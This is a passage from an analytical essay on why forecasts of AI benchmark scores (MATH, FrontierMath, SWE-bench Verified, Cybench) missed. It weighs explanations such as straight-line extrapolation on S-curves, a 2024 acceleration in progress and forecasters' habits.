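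Participants' forecasts were too low on steep trends but too high when growth was shallow or already slowing. Starting from the latest figure and adjusting too little would not alone explain this, because it would put forecasts below every rising trend. The other graphs in the session influenced their answers, but another experiment found the same tendency in people who saw only one graph. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect roughly the growth rates they are used to, and that growth in nature and society usually follows an S-curve.

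If this explanation is right, benchmark forecasts should be too low when scores climb steeply and too high when scores rise slowly or flatten out. Straight-line forecasting produces much the same pattern, so it is hard to tell from the direction of past errors which of the two caused them.

Expecting growth to slow is often sensible. Harvey and Reimers cite a comparison on 1,001 real data series in which assuming that trends would weaken improved longer-range statistical forecasts. They also cite a later comparison on 3,003 series that confirmed the result. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2023 was also more accurate because he assumed that progress would slow. The same assumption would have made a forecast less accurate in a year when progress sped up.

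### Did AI progress speed up?

Progress seems to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares one straight line through the 17 record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025 with two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, with the record rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend for a year from that date would have been about 7 points too low.

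The size and date of the change are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate for the size, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI didn't test whether progress had been accelerating smoothly all along. Ho and colleagues used a closely related method and found a similar speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of their twofold threshold. When they ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The index's scale is also partly a modelling choice. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point gain need not mean the same increase in ability at every level.

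Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. On those three, progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier models. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure used scores on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Those scores showed no acceleration, but they covered only about a year before reasoning models.

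A sound forecasting method can miss a change of trend, because the earlier data may show no sign of it. To see how large the error could be, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capability records up to September 2024 and compared its forecast with the next year's records. They deliberately chose a cutoff that would make forecasting hard, just as reasoning models arrived, and reasoning models set every later record. The forecast was still only slightly too low. But a small error in capability can produce a large error in a benchmark score, because near the middle of the example's curve, a change of one logit changes the score by 23 points.

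The acceleration came too late to explain the 2022 miss on MATH. Minerva set its record 21 months before Epoch AI's estimated date for the break, and more than eight months before the early end of the estimated range. The acceleration could explain some of the underprediction for 2024 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, since participants made their forecasts two years earlier. It could also explain why the forecasts of AI Digest's respondents for FrontierMath were about 30 points too low until OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model.

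Forecasters can extend the faster trend once it is visible. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the index extended it almost exactly, and the record in September was close to the extended trend. An acceleration can therefore cause a run of low forecasts without lasting bias, unless progress keeps accelerating.

### Old records, cautious habits and targeted training

Forecasters who start from an out-of-date top score will tend to predict too low. AI Digest's survey gave respondents a top score for Cybench that was 10 points too low. It also listed the top score on SWE-bench Verified as 55% until the organisers updated that figure several weeks after launch. Some of the lower forecasts seem to have started from 55%, but the median forecast was still too high.

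A new record can also lead people to forecast scores that are too high. After o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath rose by about 40 points and ended up too high. A writer at Epoch AI had another reason to expect a high score. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that could do most graduate-level work might score close to 75%. In practice, these levels didn't clearly separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because models could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

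Superforecasters may have brought cautious habits from forecasting politics, where the best guess is often that little will change before the deadline. This would explain why many of them first put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at a score barely above the existing record. But they also knew less about AI than many of the experts, and we can't tell from the tournament whether their forecasts were low because of habit or ignorance. They also weren't always cautious about technology, and expected far too much of carbon capture.

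AI companies may also be training their models for the tests that people forecast. Forecasters who consider only the general pace of AI progress would then underpredict scores on those tests. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Consistent with this, progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, which recent training had not focused on.

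Guesses about developers' incentives made some forecasts by AI Digest's respondents worse. Some respondents expected very high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies were competing on it, and their forecasts were too high. Many thought companies would avoid reporting good results on Cybench because strong hacking skills might bring unwanted scrutiny, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI also found that some respondents had stressed how hard the Cybench tasks were and had not extrapolated from the trend in scores. These explanations come from the few dozen respondents who gave reasons.

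### Which causes fit the errors?

The table shows whether each cause could explain four patterns in the forecasts:

| Possible cause | MATH in 2022, far too low | Superforecasters lower than experts in 2022 | FrontierMath before o3, too low | SWE-bench Verified in 2025, too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecasts on an S-curve | Yes | Only if experts made fewer of them | Yes | Yes |
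| Underestimating exponential growth | Partly | Only if experts did so less | Partly | No |
| Acceleration in 2024 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Out-of-date records | No | Partly | No | No |
| Habits from political forecasting | Unclear | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Companies training for the test | Possibly | Only if experts allowed for it more | Possibly | No |

Straight-line forecasting on an S-curve explains the most, and it is the only cause in the table that predicts errors in both directions. But it explains so much partly because it can account for either error, depending on the starting score. Few forecasters recorded their methods, so we can't tell how many extended a line. Straight-line forecasting also doesn't explain why superforecasters did worse than experts. The most likely reasons are that superforecasters knew less about recent results and were used to slower-moving subjects. Steinhardt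 suspected that some of them had missed Minerva, in which case their starting score for MATH was more than 40 points too low.

None of the six causes explains the overprediction on Humanity's Last Exam. Forecasters seem to have adjusted for earlier underpredictions, but scores on this benchmark rose more slowly.

### Did forecasters learn, or did different people answer?

AI Digest's respondents came much closer to the actual results in 2025 than superforecasters had for 2024. They may have learned from earlier misses, but they were also a different group, and most of them followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly.

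Survey respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner, so optimism alone doesn't explain the respondents' success. Knowledge of recent AI results may have mattered more. Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter, so even the less optimistic ones probably knew more about recent results than a typical superforecaster did in 2022.

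Forecasts by the same people in different years are better evidence of whether forecasters learn, and that evidence is mixed. Steinhardt corrected his low forecasts after the 2022 results, but Hypermind's crowd corrected theirs only for MATH. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has raised its estimates of AI's long-term impact, but its experts' median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was still too low.

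When AI Digest's 2026 questions resolve, the organisers could compare the people who answered in both 2025 and 2026 with those who answered only in 2026. If the returning forecasters are more accurate than equally knowledgeable newcomers, practice probably helped. If both groups do well, the 2025 result was probably due more to who took part.
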